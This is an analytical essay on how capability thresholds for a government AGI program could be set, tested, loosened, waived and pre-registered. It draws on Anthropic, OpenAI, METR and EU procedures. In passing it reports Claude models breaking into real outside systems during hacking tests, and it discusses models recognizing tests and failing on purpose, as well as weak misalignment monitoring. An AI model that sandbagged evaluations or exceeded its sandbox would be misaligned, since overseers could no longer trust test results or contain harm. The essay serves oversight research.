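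When a test goes out of date, a program can keep its threshold by putting the old and new tests on a common scale. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many of the models had taken several benchmarks, which let the researchers estimate each one's relative difficulty. A government program could give its old and new hacking tests to the same models and work out which score on the new test corresponds to 5% on the old one.

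A scale of general ability would be a poor substitute for a hacking test. Some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their position on the scale predicted, and worse on one that used images. A model that was unusually good at hacking could become dangerous while its general score still looked safe. A program at the frontier would most need the newest tests, but Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of those tests because few models have done well on them yet.

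Changes outside the laboratory can also make a capability threshold out of date. If utilities fix the flaws in the replica network, a score of 5% on the old replica indicates less danger than before. If hackers develop better software for directing AI models, a model that scored 3% last year might score 8% today without further training. The board would have to update the replica and retest old models as well as test new ones.

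### How long each decision takes

Whether a threshold can keep up depends on who has to change it. The cases below are single examples, so they give only a rough idea of the differences. The last column shows how much algorithmic efficiency would improve in the meantime if it grew sixfold a year.

| Decision | Time | Efficiency gain meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revises its own policy, February to July 2026 | About six weeks between revisions | 1.2-fold |
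| A president raises the export notice level, after October 2000 | 60 days, after preparing a report | 1.3-fold |
| A president raises the export notice level, before October 2000 | 180 days, after preparing a report | 2.4-fold |
| Congress shortens that wait, 2000 | About five months from the House amendment to law | 2.1-fold |
| The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrites its radiation rules, 2025 to 2026 | 14 months from the president's order to a proposal | 8-fold |

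Congress acted surprisingly fast here, but under unusually good conditions. Almost everyone in the House agreed, a powerful industry wanted the change, and the sponsors could attach it to a defense bill that Congress passes every year. In 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the export notice rules altogether. A change to an AGI threshold would probably be at least as controversial as that repeal, and missing the defense bill could mean waiting another year. The nuclear rulemaking was slow even though a president was pushing for it, and the commission still had to consider public comments before it could finish.

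An internal decision is by far the fastest way to change a threshold, which is useful when a test turns out to be broken. But that speed also lets a project rewrite a threshold in the weeks before a model reaches it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

These differences are another reason for Congress to fix only the acceptable risk and leave the test scores to specialists. Better algorithms do not change how much risk of a blackout the public will accept, so a figure of one in 10,000 per year could stand for decades, while the tests may need replacing every few months. A compute limit goes out of date faster than the risk figure but more slowly than the tests. If Congress writes one into law, it should let a body that can act faster lower the limit, because at a sixfold improvement per year, a two-year delay leaves it 36 times too loose.

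More time for review does not guarantee a better decision. In the debate over the export limits, Thompson admitted that Congress had not always used the months it had, saying "we have sometimes sat on our hands".

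## Whether outsiders know enough to set and judge thresholds

An outside body that can change a threshold within a week is useful only if it knows what the new level should be. Supporters of leadership control doubt that it would, arguing that only the people who build a model understand it and that outsiders see only what the builders choose to show them. Supporters of outside control answer that the builders are uncertain too, and that the law can give outsiders the access they lack.

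Access to the program can teach outsiders only what somebody already knows. The builders could give them test logs or records of attempted break-ins at the data center, but the builders themselves have no reliable account of how a model would behave if it detected that it was not being monitored. The more the builders share outsiders' uncertainty, the weaker their claim to decide alone, although an outside board would also be guessing.

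### What builders don't know about their own models

Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly come close to a threshold but nobody can tell whether it has crossed it. Its example is biology, where a model that passes the company's quick tests may still be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic therefore supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial finished.

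Even a fast trial might be inconclusive. Suppose a model's help raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task from 20% to 35%. A trial of 150 novices, half of them with the model's help, would find a statistically significant difference only a little more than half the time. If it found no significant difference, the model might be harmless or the trial might have been too small. Anthropic does not treat this ambiguity as reassuring. In an October reply to a critic, printed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei gave "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as one reason for the company's strict biology filters.

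Anthropic has similar trouble measuring automated AI research. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests have saturated, which left it less confident that the risk is low. Anthropic also lists among the limits of its August assessment that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognize tests more often than it thinks. A model that recognized the utility test could fail on purpose, in which case even 59 failures in a row would not show that it was unable to pass.

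Builders also miss facts about their own operations that someone could have checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A safety case written in that period could have relied on filters that were not running.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth case. A request from an outside organization, METR, helped uncover it in August, when staff found the overlooked transcripts while gathering material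 for METR. But another outside organization had built the tests in which all four incidents occurred, so involving outsiders can also add risks.

### When testers cannot rule out a crossing

For a model in the zone of ambiguity, the rule for doubtful cases matters as much as the threshold. Suppose testers give the utility model 59 attempts and need 95% confidence for any firm finding. The cautious rule, which treats doubt as a crossing, stops work after one success, while the permissive rule lets work continue until the seventh success.

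| Model's true success rate | Chance that work stops, cautious rule | Chance that work stops, permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 45% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 95% | 3% |
| 10% | Over 99% | 38% |
| 20% | Over 99% | 96% |

The cautious rule stops a model half the time when its true rate is about 1.2%, while the permissive rule does so when the rate is about 11%. An official who could choose between the rules could therefore change the effective threshold roughly tenfold without changing the 5% in the statute.

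More testing narrows the gap. With 1,000 attempts, the two figures would be about 4% and 6%. The cautious rule gives the project a reason to run those attempts, because it can't proceed while the result is uncertain. The permissive rule lets the project continue despite the uncertainty, so it gains by testing as little as possible.

When companies have chosen caution, as OpenAI did with its partial pause in August 2026, they interpreted their own policies, and they could interpret them differently next time.

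Being this cautious would stop a model with a true rate of 1% almost half the time. In a field such as biology, where no available test is conclusive, it could stop work indefinitely. A project that cannot prove its model is too weak to be dangerous can still use a safety case to try to prove that nobody will be able to steal or misuse it.

Nobody needs inside knowledge of a model to write this rule. Congress could require the cautious version, specify the 95%, and count a failed attempt only if the testers had seriously tried to elicit the capability.

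Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold also makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a crossing would help convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its case weak. A president who wanted China to join a pause would have the same problem if the board could report only that it couldn't rule out a crossing.

### What outside reviewers have found

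In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three outside researchers at METR, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

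An AGI program could not rely on that reasoning for long, because it aims to build models that are capable enough. Its safety case would then have to depend on the safeguards and training that the reviewers found less convincing.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of Congress who read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

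Reviewers can also reject a builder's argument but accept its conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version as described in an updated review. Anthropic had no legal duty to satisfy the reviewers, so their influence depended on its cooperation.

Some of the evidence reviewers have relied on would not exist in a secret program. For example, in its March review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave some weight to the weeks the model had already spent in public use without a major incident.

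The best evidence on whether AI developers know more than outsiders comes from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, but METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The insiders' remaining advantage therefore seems to have been small once the outsiders had access. The two groups may also share assumptions that other experts would question, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

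In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that outsiders should spend most of their effort checking AI companies' claims. She argues that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. She wants outside researchers to form their own hypotheses, gather evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge whether the evaluators are incompetent or too friendly to the company.

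Classification would prevent most of that publication in a government program. A partial substitute would be to give the same evidence to two cleared teams and have each write its findings before talking to the other. If they disagreed widely, the board would at least learn how much the findings depended on judgment.

### Access, publication and redaction

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced better terms for six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) that the six received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal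 tools as Anthropic's risk team.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto the review or redact any of it |
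| Six METR staff inside Anthropic | Nearly everything its own risk team can use | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Even a limited power to redact can hide a lot. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's October study of AI's effect on research, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. A government program could do better by showing everything to the board and the cleared members of Congress, and redacting only what the public sees.

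Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, its staff are too close to the company's, and Anthropic can take back any authority it has given. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of them. Congress could fix the problem of revocable authority by writing access into law. The staffing shortage and the close ties are harder to fix, because few people can do this work and they tend to know one another.

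The staffing problem is serious because there is so much material to review. After finding the fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and an automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for a closer look. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 13 years of working days to get through the flagged ones. Anthropic used Claude for the job. An outside team would also need AI to do most of its reading, and if it borrowed the project's own model, it would be relying on the system it was supposed to check. It should have models from another developer and the computing power to run them.

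### Can outsiders derive a threshold?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, is a useful test of what outsiders know because its authors work outside the companies and used mainly public evidence. They tried to work out common thresholds for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research.

For hacking and biology, they use the expected-harm formula described earlier (attempts times chance of success times harm per success) and count only the harm a model adds. Suppose that without AI, attackers would make 40 attempts a year on power utilities, 1% would succeed, and each success would cost $1 billion, for an expected harm of $400 million a year. If anyone could use the model, there might be 60 attempts a year with a 3% chance of success. The expected harm would then be $1.8 billion a year, of which the model adds $1.4 billion.

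Anterola and colleagues then adjust for who can access the model. They assume that harm is proportional to exposure, which they set at 1 for a model available to anyone through a public service. If the government in the example accepted at most $100 million of added harm, it would have to cut exposure to about 7% of the public-service level. An AGI program would not release its model, so its exposure would come from thieves and its own staff.

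One paper used its own estimates for a model that could complete a full network attack, and found that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That figure assumes cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Changing only that estimate across its plausible range, from $100 billion to $1 trillion, moves the result from about 7.5% to 0.75%. The paper acknowledges that many of the other inputs are its own guesses.

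Their proposed threshold for hacking does not depend on any of these figures. The test is a simulated company network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model crosses the lowest threshold if it completes the attack even once within a fixed limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model released before 2026 had done so. Two models released that April have succeeded, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten in its more recent evaluation. The authors chose this level because it is easier to see that a model has begun to succeed than to agree on whether a particular success rate, such as 5%, is the right threshold.

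The proposal has statistical problems, however. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky attempt can't decide the result, but with the chosen method a single success meets that requirement, however many attempts fail. The paper also lists several models that failed every attempt as having a success rate below 5%. Ten straight failures rule out only rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. A board could correct these errors by running more attempts and adopting the cautious rule for doubtful cases.

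The lowest threshold would also be of little use for stopping an AGI program, because commercial models have already passed it, though it could trigger safeguards from the first day. Of the stricter levels proposed above it, the highest concerns models that can break into well-defended targets without help. That level is closest to the utility example, and outsiders have much less evidence on it.

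The paper could not support any numerical threshold for biological weapons, but Anthropic had found much the same gap in the evidence despite far better access to its own models. Letting the developers set the thresholds would not fill that gap.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring how fast AI is progressing, establishing the normal trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it, rather than estimating harm. Their threshold covers the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use. Outsiders can do much of the measurement with published scores when companies release their models, but a secret program would have to give them its results. The method may also detect an acceleration only after it has begun, so a government would want an alert threshold well before that point.

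Setting a threshold requires more than knowledge of the model. In the utility example, the builders can best estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, though outsiders with access to the model can test it themselves. But the right threshold also depends on how skilled foreign spies are at stealing the model and what they would do with it. Intelligence agencies know more about both than the builders do. The project's leaders would have to ask the agencies for estimates, and a board with security clearances could do the same.

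### Which powers outsiders could hold now

| Power | Can outsiders hold it now? | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable risk | Yes | A clear account of the possible harms |
| Turning it into a testable level | Provisionally for hacking and AI research, not for biology | Intelligence on theft and attacks, the project's security records, and faster laboratory studies |
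| Judging whether a model has crossed it | For hacking, if they can test the model themselves | Permanent staff, their own computing power, and unredacted logs |
| Changing the level | Only where they could set it | The same evidence, updated as the program learns more |
| Granting a waiver | For technical reasons such as a faulty test | Intelligence on rivals, if the reason is a foreign program |

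Congress can already choose the acceptable risk and write the rule for doubtful cases. Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is the next most practical power to move outside the project. METR's experience suggests that a few skilled people with good access can find weaknesses in a builder's argument within months. But they reviewed reports, and a board ruling on every checkpoint would have to run tests continuously. It would need people who can draw out a model's full hacking ability, a separate team to try breaking into the data center, and biologists with a laboratory.

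Most of this staff would need clearances for both the model and the intelligence on rival states. Clearances often take months, and the executive branch decides who gets them, so a president could weaken the board by delaying or denying its experts' clearances. Congress could guard against this by withholding money for training until the board's testers were cleared and working inside the project.

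## Rules for changing a threshold while the program is running

Even a well-staffed board would base its first thresholds partly on guesses, so some would have to change. The program might discover a danger that nobody had thought to test for, find that a test was broken, or gather good evidence that a threshold was too strict. But whoever can easily change a threshold controls it, regardless of who chose it. If Congress set the 5% in the utility example but let the director revise it "as needed", the director would control that threshold.

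OpenAI faced this situation in August 2026. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it had committed to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by August 18, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching those levels. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

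OpenAI therefore decided when its model had reached the level, what safeguards the level required and when work could resume. It seems to have used that power cautiously. According to Axios, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. A ban on all late changes would block stricter rules like this one as well as looser ones.

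### Four existing procedures

The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, but legislators can block the change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law on the legislators' behalf.

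Under the European Commission's *Article 97*, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the change, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The change takes effect only if neither objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can revoke the Commission's power to make changes at any time, although earlier changes stay in force. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

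This procedure has not produced quick updates. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the limit within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had listed a review of the limit among the Commission's priorities for the year.

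An instruction to reflect the state of the art would suit an AGI program badly, as would market-based limits like those on computer exports. But the European Commission can also place a single model under the stricter rules even if its training stayed below the threshold, for instance after an alert from a scientific panel. That power would be worth copying, because an AGI board could use it to stop one unexpectedly dangerous model without first agreeing on a new threshold for all of them.

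In California, the Department of Technology reviews each year whether the definitions in SB 53 still work and recommends changes, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The law directs the department to favor definitions that are simple to apply, that developers can use before training, and that outsiders can verify. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that policymakers consider the same qualities.

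At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic publishes each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect.

OpenAI's board has a weaker role in changing the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May to apply its safety policy to Californian and European law. The legal department runs the process and presents important changes to a board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but there is no stated requirement for either to approve them. The company must publish a change and the reasons for it within 30 days of making it.

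| Procedure | Who can start a change | Who must agree | When outsiders learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Parliament and the Council, by not objecting | Usually at least three months before it takes effect |
| California SB 53 | Any legislator | The legislature and the governor | While the bill is pending |
| Anthropic's policy | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board, after consulting the trust | By the day it takes effect |
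| OpenAI's governance framework | Seven officials and groups within the company | No approval by a board stated | Up to 30 days after the change |

None of the four makes a threshold harder to loosen than to tighten. Anthropic comes closest. It will try not to weaken its published safety goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them", but that rule does not cover its capability thresholds.

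### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

Hastings-Woodhouse would make it much easier to stop a training run than to restart it. A law could treat thresholds similarly, letting the director act alone to tighten a threshold but requiring four of five board members to loosen it, since a threshold that is too loose may also allow irreversible harm.

US environmental law has worked this way for decades. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory that renews its pollution permit normally cannot get looser limits than before. One exception is for new information that would have justified a looser limit in the first place, but the act excludes revised test methods from this exception.

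Congress also barred the Energy Department from weakening its efficiency standards for appliances. In its last days, the Clinton administration issued a rule requiring new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to replace this with a 20% improvement, but a federal appeals court blocked the change in 2004. A ban on loosening can bind a new president, at least when someone has standing to sue, and standing would be much harder to get in a secret program.

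However, if the 30% standard had been a mistake, only Congress could have corrected it. A board that knew it could never loosen a threshold might also choose a lax one at the start, to avoid being stuck with one that was too strict. Both problems are reasons to make loosening difficult but not impossible.

Making thresholds easy to tighten also has risks. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that an insider could sabotage the project by pretending to have safety concerns, so she requires more senior approval the longer a pause lasts. Similarly, any tightening by the director could lapse after 30 days unless the board confirmed it. This would also make it harder for a president who opposed the program to stop it by quietly setting impossible thresholds.

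### Who may propose a change and who must agree

If only the project's leaders can propose changes, a threshold that is too loose may never come up for discussion. Under Anthropic's policy, the board can approve changes but is not listed among those who propose them. OpenAI's list of people who can propose changes is longer and includes its heads of safety and information security, who have more reason to ask for a stricter rule, but everyone on it works for the company.

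The law could let board members, testers and technical staff propose a tighter threshold, but require a named senior official to sign any request for a looser one. Congress would then know whom to question about it. The board would spend some time on weak proposals, but it could reject those quickly.

If Congress wants a veto over changes as well, it cannot copy the European procedure. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. It has to pass a bill, which the president can veto. If a looser threshold took effect unless Congress objected, as under the old export rule for fast computers, the president could veto the objection and keep the new threshold. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted.

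Reversing the default gives Congress much more power. If a looser threshold has no effect until Congress approves it by law, a majority in either chamber can block it, and 41 senators usually can too. To reduce the delay, the same statute could guarantee a vote within 30 days and bar a filibuster, as Congress has done for trade agreements. This procedure would suit changes to a statutory ceiling. For smaller changes below the ceiling, the board's approval and a notice to the defense committees would probably be enough.

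### Waiting periods and bans near a threshold

A waiting period gives others time to examine a change, and it reduces the temptation to loosen a threshold for a model that is about to cross it. On the growth curve described earlier, the best models took about 100 days to go from the alert threshold of 1% to the main threshold of 5%. If every loosening had to wait 120 days, one requested on the day of the alert would take effect about 20 days after the model reached the main threshold. Tightening should take effect immediately.

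A stricter law could ban loosening a threshold while any model is in training or above its alert threshold. Taken literally, that ban might never end, because a program at the frontier almost always has a model in training, and once one model has scored above 1%, its successors usually will too.

A more practical ban would apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. Similarly, the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members cannot raise their own pay for the current term. The ban would also have to count a model made by further training an old one as the same model. Otherwise, the project could stop a run for a day, rename the model and start again under the looser threshold.

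This ban would block some correct changes, since good evidence often arrives late. But it would not stop a safe model from going ahead, because the project could still present a safety case for it. The project would then have to use the same evidence to show that this particular model is safe enough, which would not weaken the rule for later models.

### Reasons, expiry dates and records

A law could allow a threshold to be loosened only on the basis of evidence that the board lacked when it set the threshold and that would have justified a looser one at the time. Better estimates of how an attack works could meet this standard, but a rival's progress, the cost of safeguards or a president's deadline could not. A rival's progress might still justify a waiver.

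This rule could make bad guesses hard to correct. If the board chose 5% with almost no evidence, the project might be unable to point to anything that had changed. The law should also allow the board to correct a documented mistake, including a figure that never had a sound basis. The board could reject any requested change smaller than the margin of error in the evidence, which would prevent a series of small increases from adding up to a large one.

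Scheduled reviews help with thresholds that nobody has a strong reason to question. OpenAI promises to assess its governance framework at least once a year. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to reconsidering all its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of required safeguards. An AGI program could use both yearly reviews and reviews triggered by new safeguards. A year is a long time in AI, and a review tied only to new safeguards might never happen.

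If the law puts an expiry date on the threshold itself, and that date passes during a deadlock, the project has no limit. It would be safer for each loosening of the threshold to expire after a year, so that the old threshold returns unless the board votes again. However, renewals can become a formality. Congress repeatedly extended Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the basis for the phone-records program described earlier, before letting it lapse in 2020.

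Records of changes make such a pattern easier to see. By May 2026, Anthropic had published redlines, which mark every change in wording, for four of the seven revisions on its policy page. The page listed none for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so a reader would have had to compare it with the previous version to find every change.

A company's own label for a change can also mislead. Anthropic said on its website that its April 2026 edits did not "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the policy's changelog, it said much the same but added that the new definition of the AI research threshold involved "some substantive changes". If a law let the project make clarifications without the board's approval, the project would have a reason to call every change a clarification.

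The defense committees could receive every version of the thresholds with the changes marked, along with the reasons, the votes and any dissents. The log should include requests that the board refused, so that readers can tell a repeated request from a new one. The program could publish how many thresholds it loosened and tightened each year, which would reveal little about the models to a foreign government.

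### Changing the test or the consequence instead

A project that cannot raise a threshold may be able to get the same result by changing something else. In the utility example, there are three ways to let a model at 8% through.

| What changes | How the model gets through | A rule that would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | It rises from 5% to 10% | Four of five board votes and a 120-day wait |
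| The test | The model loses a useful tool and scores 4% | Run both versions on the same models, and treat a lower score as a loosening |
| The consequence | Reaching 5% requires a report instead of a halt | The same votes and wait as for raising the threshold |

Developers can easily change their tests without following the formal procedure. In 2024, Anthropic replaced the tasks it had specified for measuring a model's ability to work on its own, without first revising its policy. It acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a revision. The company thought the new tests were better, and it may have been right, but a less careful developer could use the same freedom to pick easier ones. Hastings-Woodhouse requires a simple majority for new evaluation techniques, which makes sense only if the new tests are at least as demanding as the old ones.

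The project still needs a quick way to repair a broken test. Removing a stray password from the test files, as in the earlier example, shouldn't require a 120-day wait. The testers could fix the mistake, rerun all the attempts, and report both scores. They should also look for errors that made the test too hard, such as a tool that crashed during the failed attempts.

To prevent people from using test repairs to retry until the model passes, the law could require that someone who does not know the score decide whether a flaw is serious enough to invalidate a result. That person would have no reason to be stricter about flaws that hurt the model than about flaws that helped it. This would take extra staff, and in a small program it might be hard to keep the score from them.

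Changes to what happens when a threshold is crossed are easier to recognize but have just as much effect. Under OpenAI's framework, the company decides which safeguards would end a halt at the Critical level and whether it has them in place. In a government program, the board should have to approve both the required safeguards and the evidence that the project has them in place before work resumes.

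### Emergency waivers

Even a board that can meet the next day may be too slow in some emergencies, such as the attack on power companies imagined earlier. If the law allowed no exception, the president might ignore it or stretch its meaning, and then no limits would apply to the decision.

Under a narrow waiver, the president would personally approve one model for one stated purpose, for up to 30 days. The president would have to notify the board and the cleared members of Congress within 48 hours, the deadline the War Powers Resolution sets for reporting military action. As with the Pentagon's waivers for autonomous weapons, Congress would learn of the decision only afterwards, so the 30-day limit would be the main protection.

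Under the risk formula, a model at 8% carries a yearly risk of 1.6 in 10,000, compared with the accepted 1 in 10,000. Operating it for 30 days under a waiver adds only about one chance in 200,000 to what the threshold already allows, provided that using it in the emergency does not make theft easier. Each waiver can therefore look harmless, but twelve in a row would keep the risk 60% above the accepted level for almost the whole year.

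American presidents have often turned temporary exceptions into routine ones. In 1995, Congress passed a law that would limit the State Department's building funds if the US embassy in Israel had not moved to Jerusalem by 1999. The president could suspend the limit for six months at a time to protect national security, and presidents from both parties did so every six months until 2017.

National emergencies show the same pattern. They lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979. In 2019, both chambers of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto.

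An expiry date therefore does little if the person who granted the waiver can also renew it. For an AGI program, the law could require the board's approval for the first renewal and an act of Congress for any after that. It could limit emergency waivers of any one threshold to a total of 60 days a year across all models, so that the president couldn't avoid the renewal rules by repeatedly issuing new waivers. The law could also require the board to review any threshold the president had waived twice, because frequent emergencies might mean the threshold was too strict.

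The time limit on an AGI waiver should start with an event that is hard to dispute, such as the president's signature. In 2011, the Obama administration continued military operations in Libya beyond the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". If a waiver's time limit started only when the model entered "operational use", officials could argue for months about whether it had.

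### An invented case: a request in month 8

Suppose that in month 8 of a government AGI program, a model still in training succeeds in 20 of 1,000 attempts on the utility test, or 2%, which is above the alert threshold of 1%. Staff expect the finished model to score about 5.5% in month 10, and the president has promised a demonstration in month 11. The leaders ask to raise the main threshold from 5% to 6%. They argue that new guards and locks have cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1.67%, which would justify the new figure under the risk formula.

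The evidence cannot support even this seemingly modest request. Break-in exercises might reveal a tenfold improvement in security, but no realistic number of them could distinguish a 2% yearly chance of theft from 1.67%. The change would also gain the project very little, because models go from 5% to 6% in about 12 days on the earlier growth curve. Under the cautious rule, testers would need about 5,600 attempts to have an even chance of showing that a model at 5.5% was below 6%.

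| Arrangement | When a decision is likely | Evidence required | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed statute | Month 13 or later | None, though Congress may hold hearings | Work stops in month 10 |
| Binding board | After about six weeks | A new risk estimate and outside break-in tests | The board refuses but offers to consider a safety case |
| Leadership alone | Within a week | Whatever the director asks for | The threshold rises to 6% |
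| Mixed design with the rules above | The same day for this model | A safety case for this model, or new evidence for later ones | The threshold stays at 5%, and the board rules on the model by month 10 |

The dates are rough guesses. Five months would be fast for Congress to amend the fixed statute, and is about as long as it took to shorten the export waiting period in 2000. If the statute simply banned further training at 5%, training could not restart even with an excellent safety case. A frightened Congress might act sooner, but nothing would oblige it to stop at 6%.

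The binding board would probably see that the claimed improvement was smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The leaders might then propose a revised test with fewer tools. If a simple majority could approve the change, three of the five members could let the model pass even though the other two thought it dangerous.

If leadership alone controlled the threshold, the first increase might lead to another. Suppose the finished model succeeded in 55 of 1,000 attempts. Testers could be 95% confident only that its true rate was below about 7%, so a cautious tester would still stop it under the new threshold of 6%. Leadership could then raise the threshold by another fifth, to 7.2%, and the model would pass in time for the demonstration.

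In the mixed design, the leaders could not loosen the threshold for a model already in training, so they would have two months to prepare a safety case. Their evidence would include the new guards and locks and any restrictions on who could use the model. The board might let training finish if the model stayed in one building and a hired team failed to break in. If the safety case was weak, the project would miss the demonstration.

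If security had instead improved tenfold, the formula would support a threshold of 50%, and outside tests might confirm much of the improvement. The board could approve an increase up to the statutory ceiling of 25%, but only for models whose training began after the 120-day wait. The current model would still need its own safety case, which should be much easier to make.

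## Registering thresholds and predictions before training

When the leaders in that example ask for 6%, they might also claim that 5% was only a rough guide, or that nobody meant the test to count break-ins with a stolen password. The board could check such claims if the project had pre-registered its plans. Scientists use pre-registration to separate predictions from explanations they think of after seeing the results. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for requiring pre-registration in AI research, warns that researchers become overconfident when they present these explanations as predictions.

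### What the project deposits

Before a large training run, the project gives a body outside its chain of command a dated record of its thresholds, its tests, the effort it will put into elicitation, the scores it expects, its response to each possible result, and the name of the person who will judge the outcome. If a board has to approve the run, it can refuse until the record is complete. After the tests, the outside body compares the results with the record. The project may depart from the plan, for instance to repair a broken test, but it must explain every departure in writing.

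The thresholds have to be precise enough to prevent later arguments about what they mean. Pistillo (2025) reports in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that, under British government guidance, several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. His example of wording they could reasonably disagree about is "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, from OpenAI's first framework. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared company frameworks in September 2025, only xAI's specified the benchmarks the company would use, but it did not give scores that would trigger a response.

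The test list should include the rules for dropping a task or discarding an attempt, because someone who has seen the results could otherwise discard the successes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reports on AI tests, asks developers to state how they will select and exclude tasks, with a timestamp that others can verify. Developers can set these rules for models that don't exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers registered a plan on March 25, 2026, with fixed data, 11 test configurations and rules for excluding answers, then applied it to six models that came out later.

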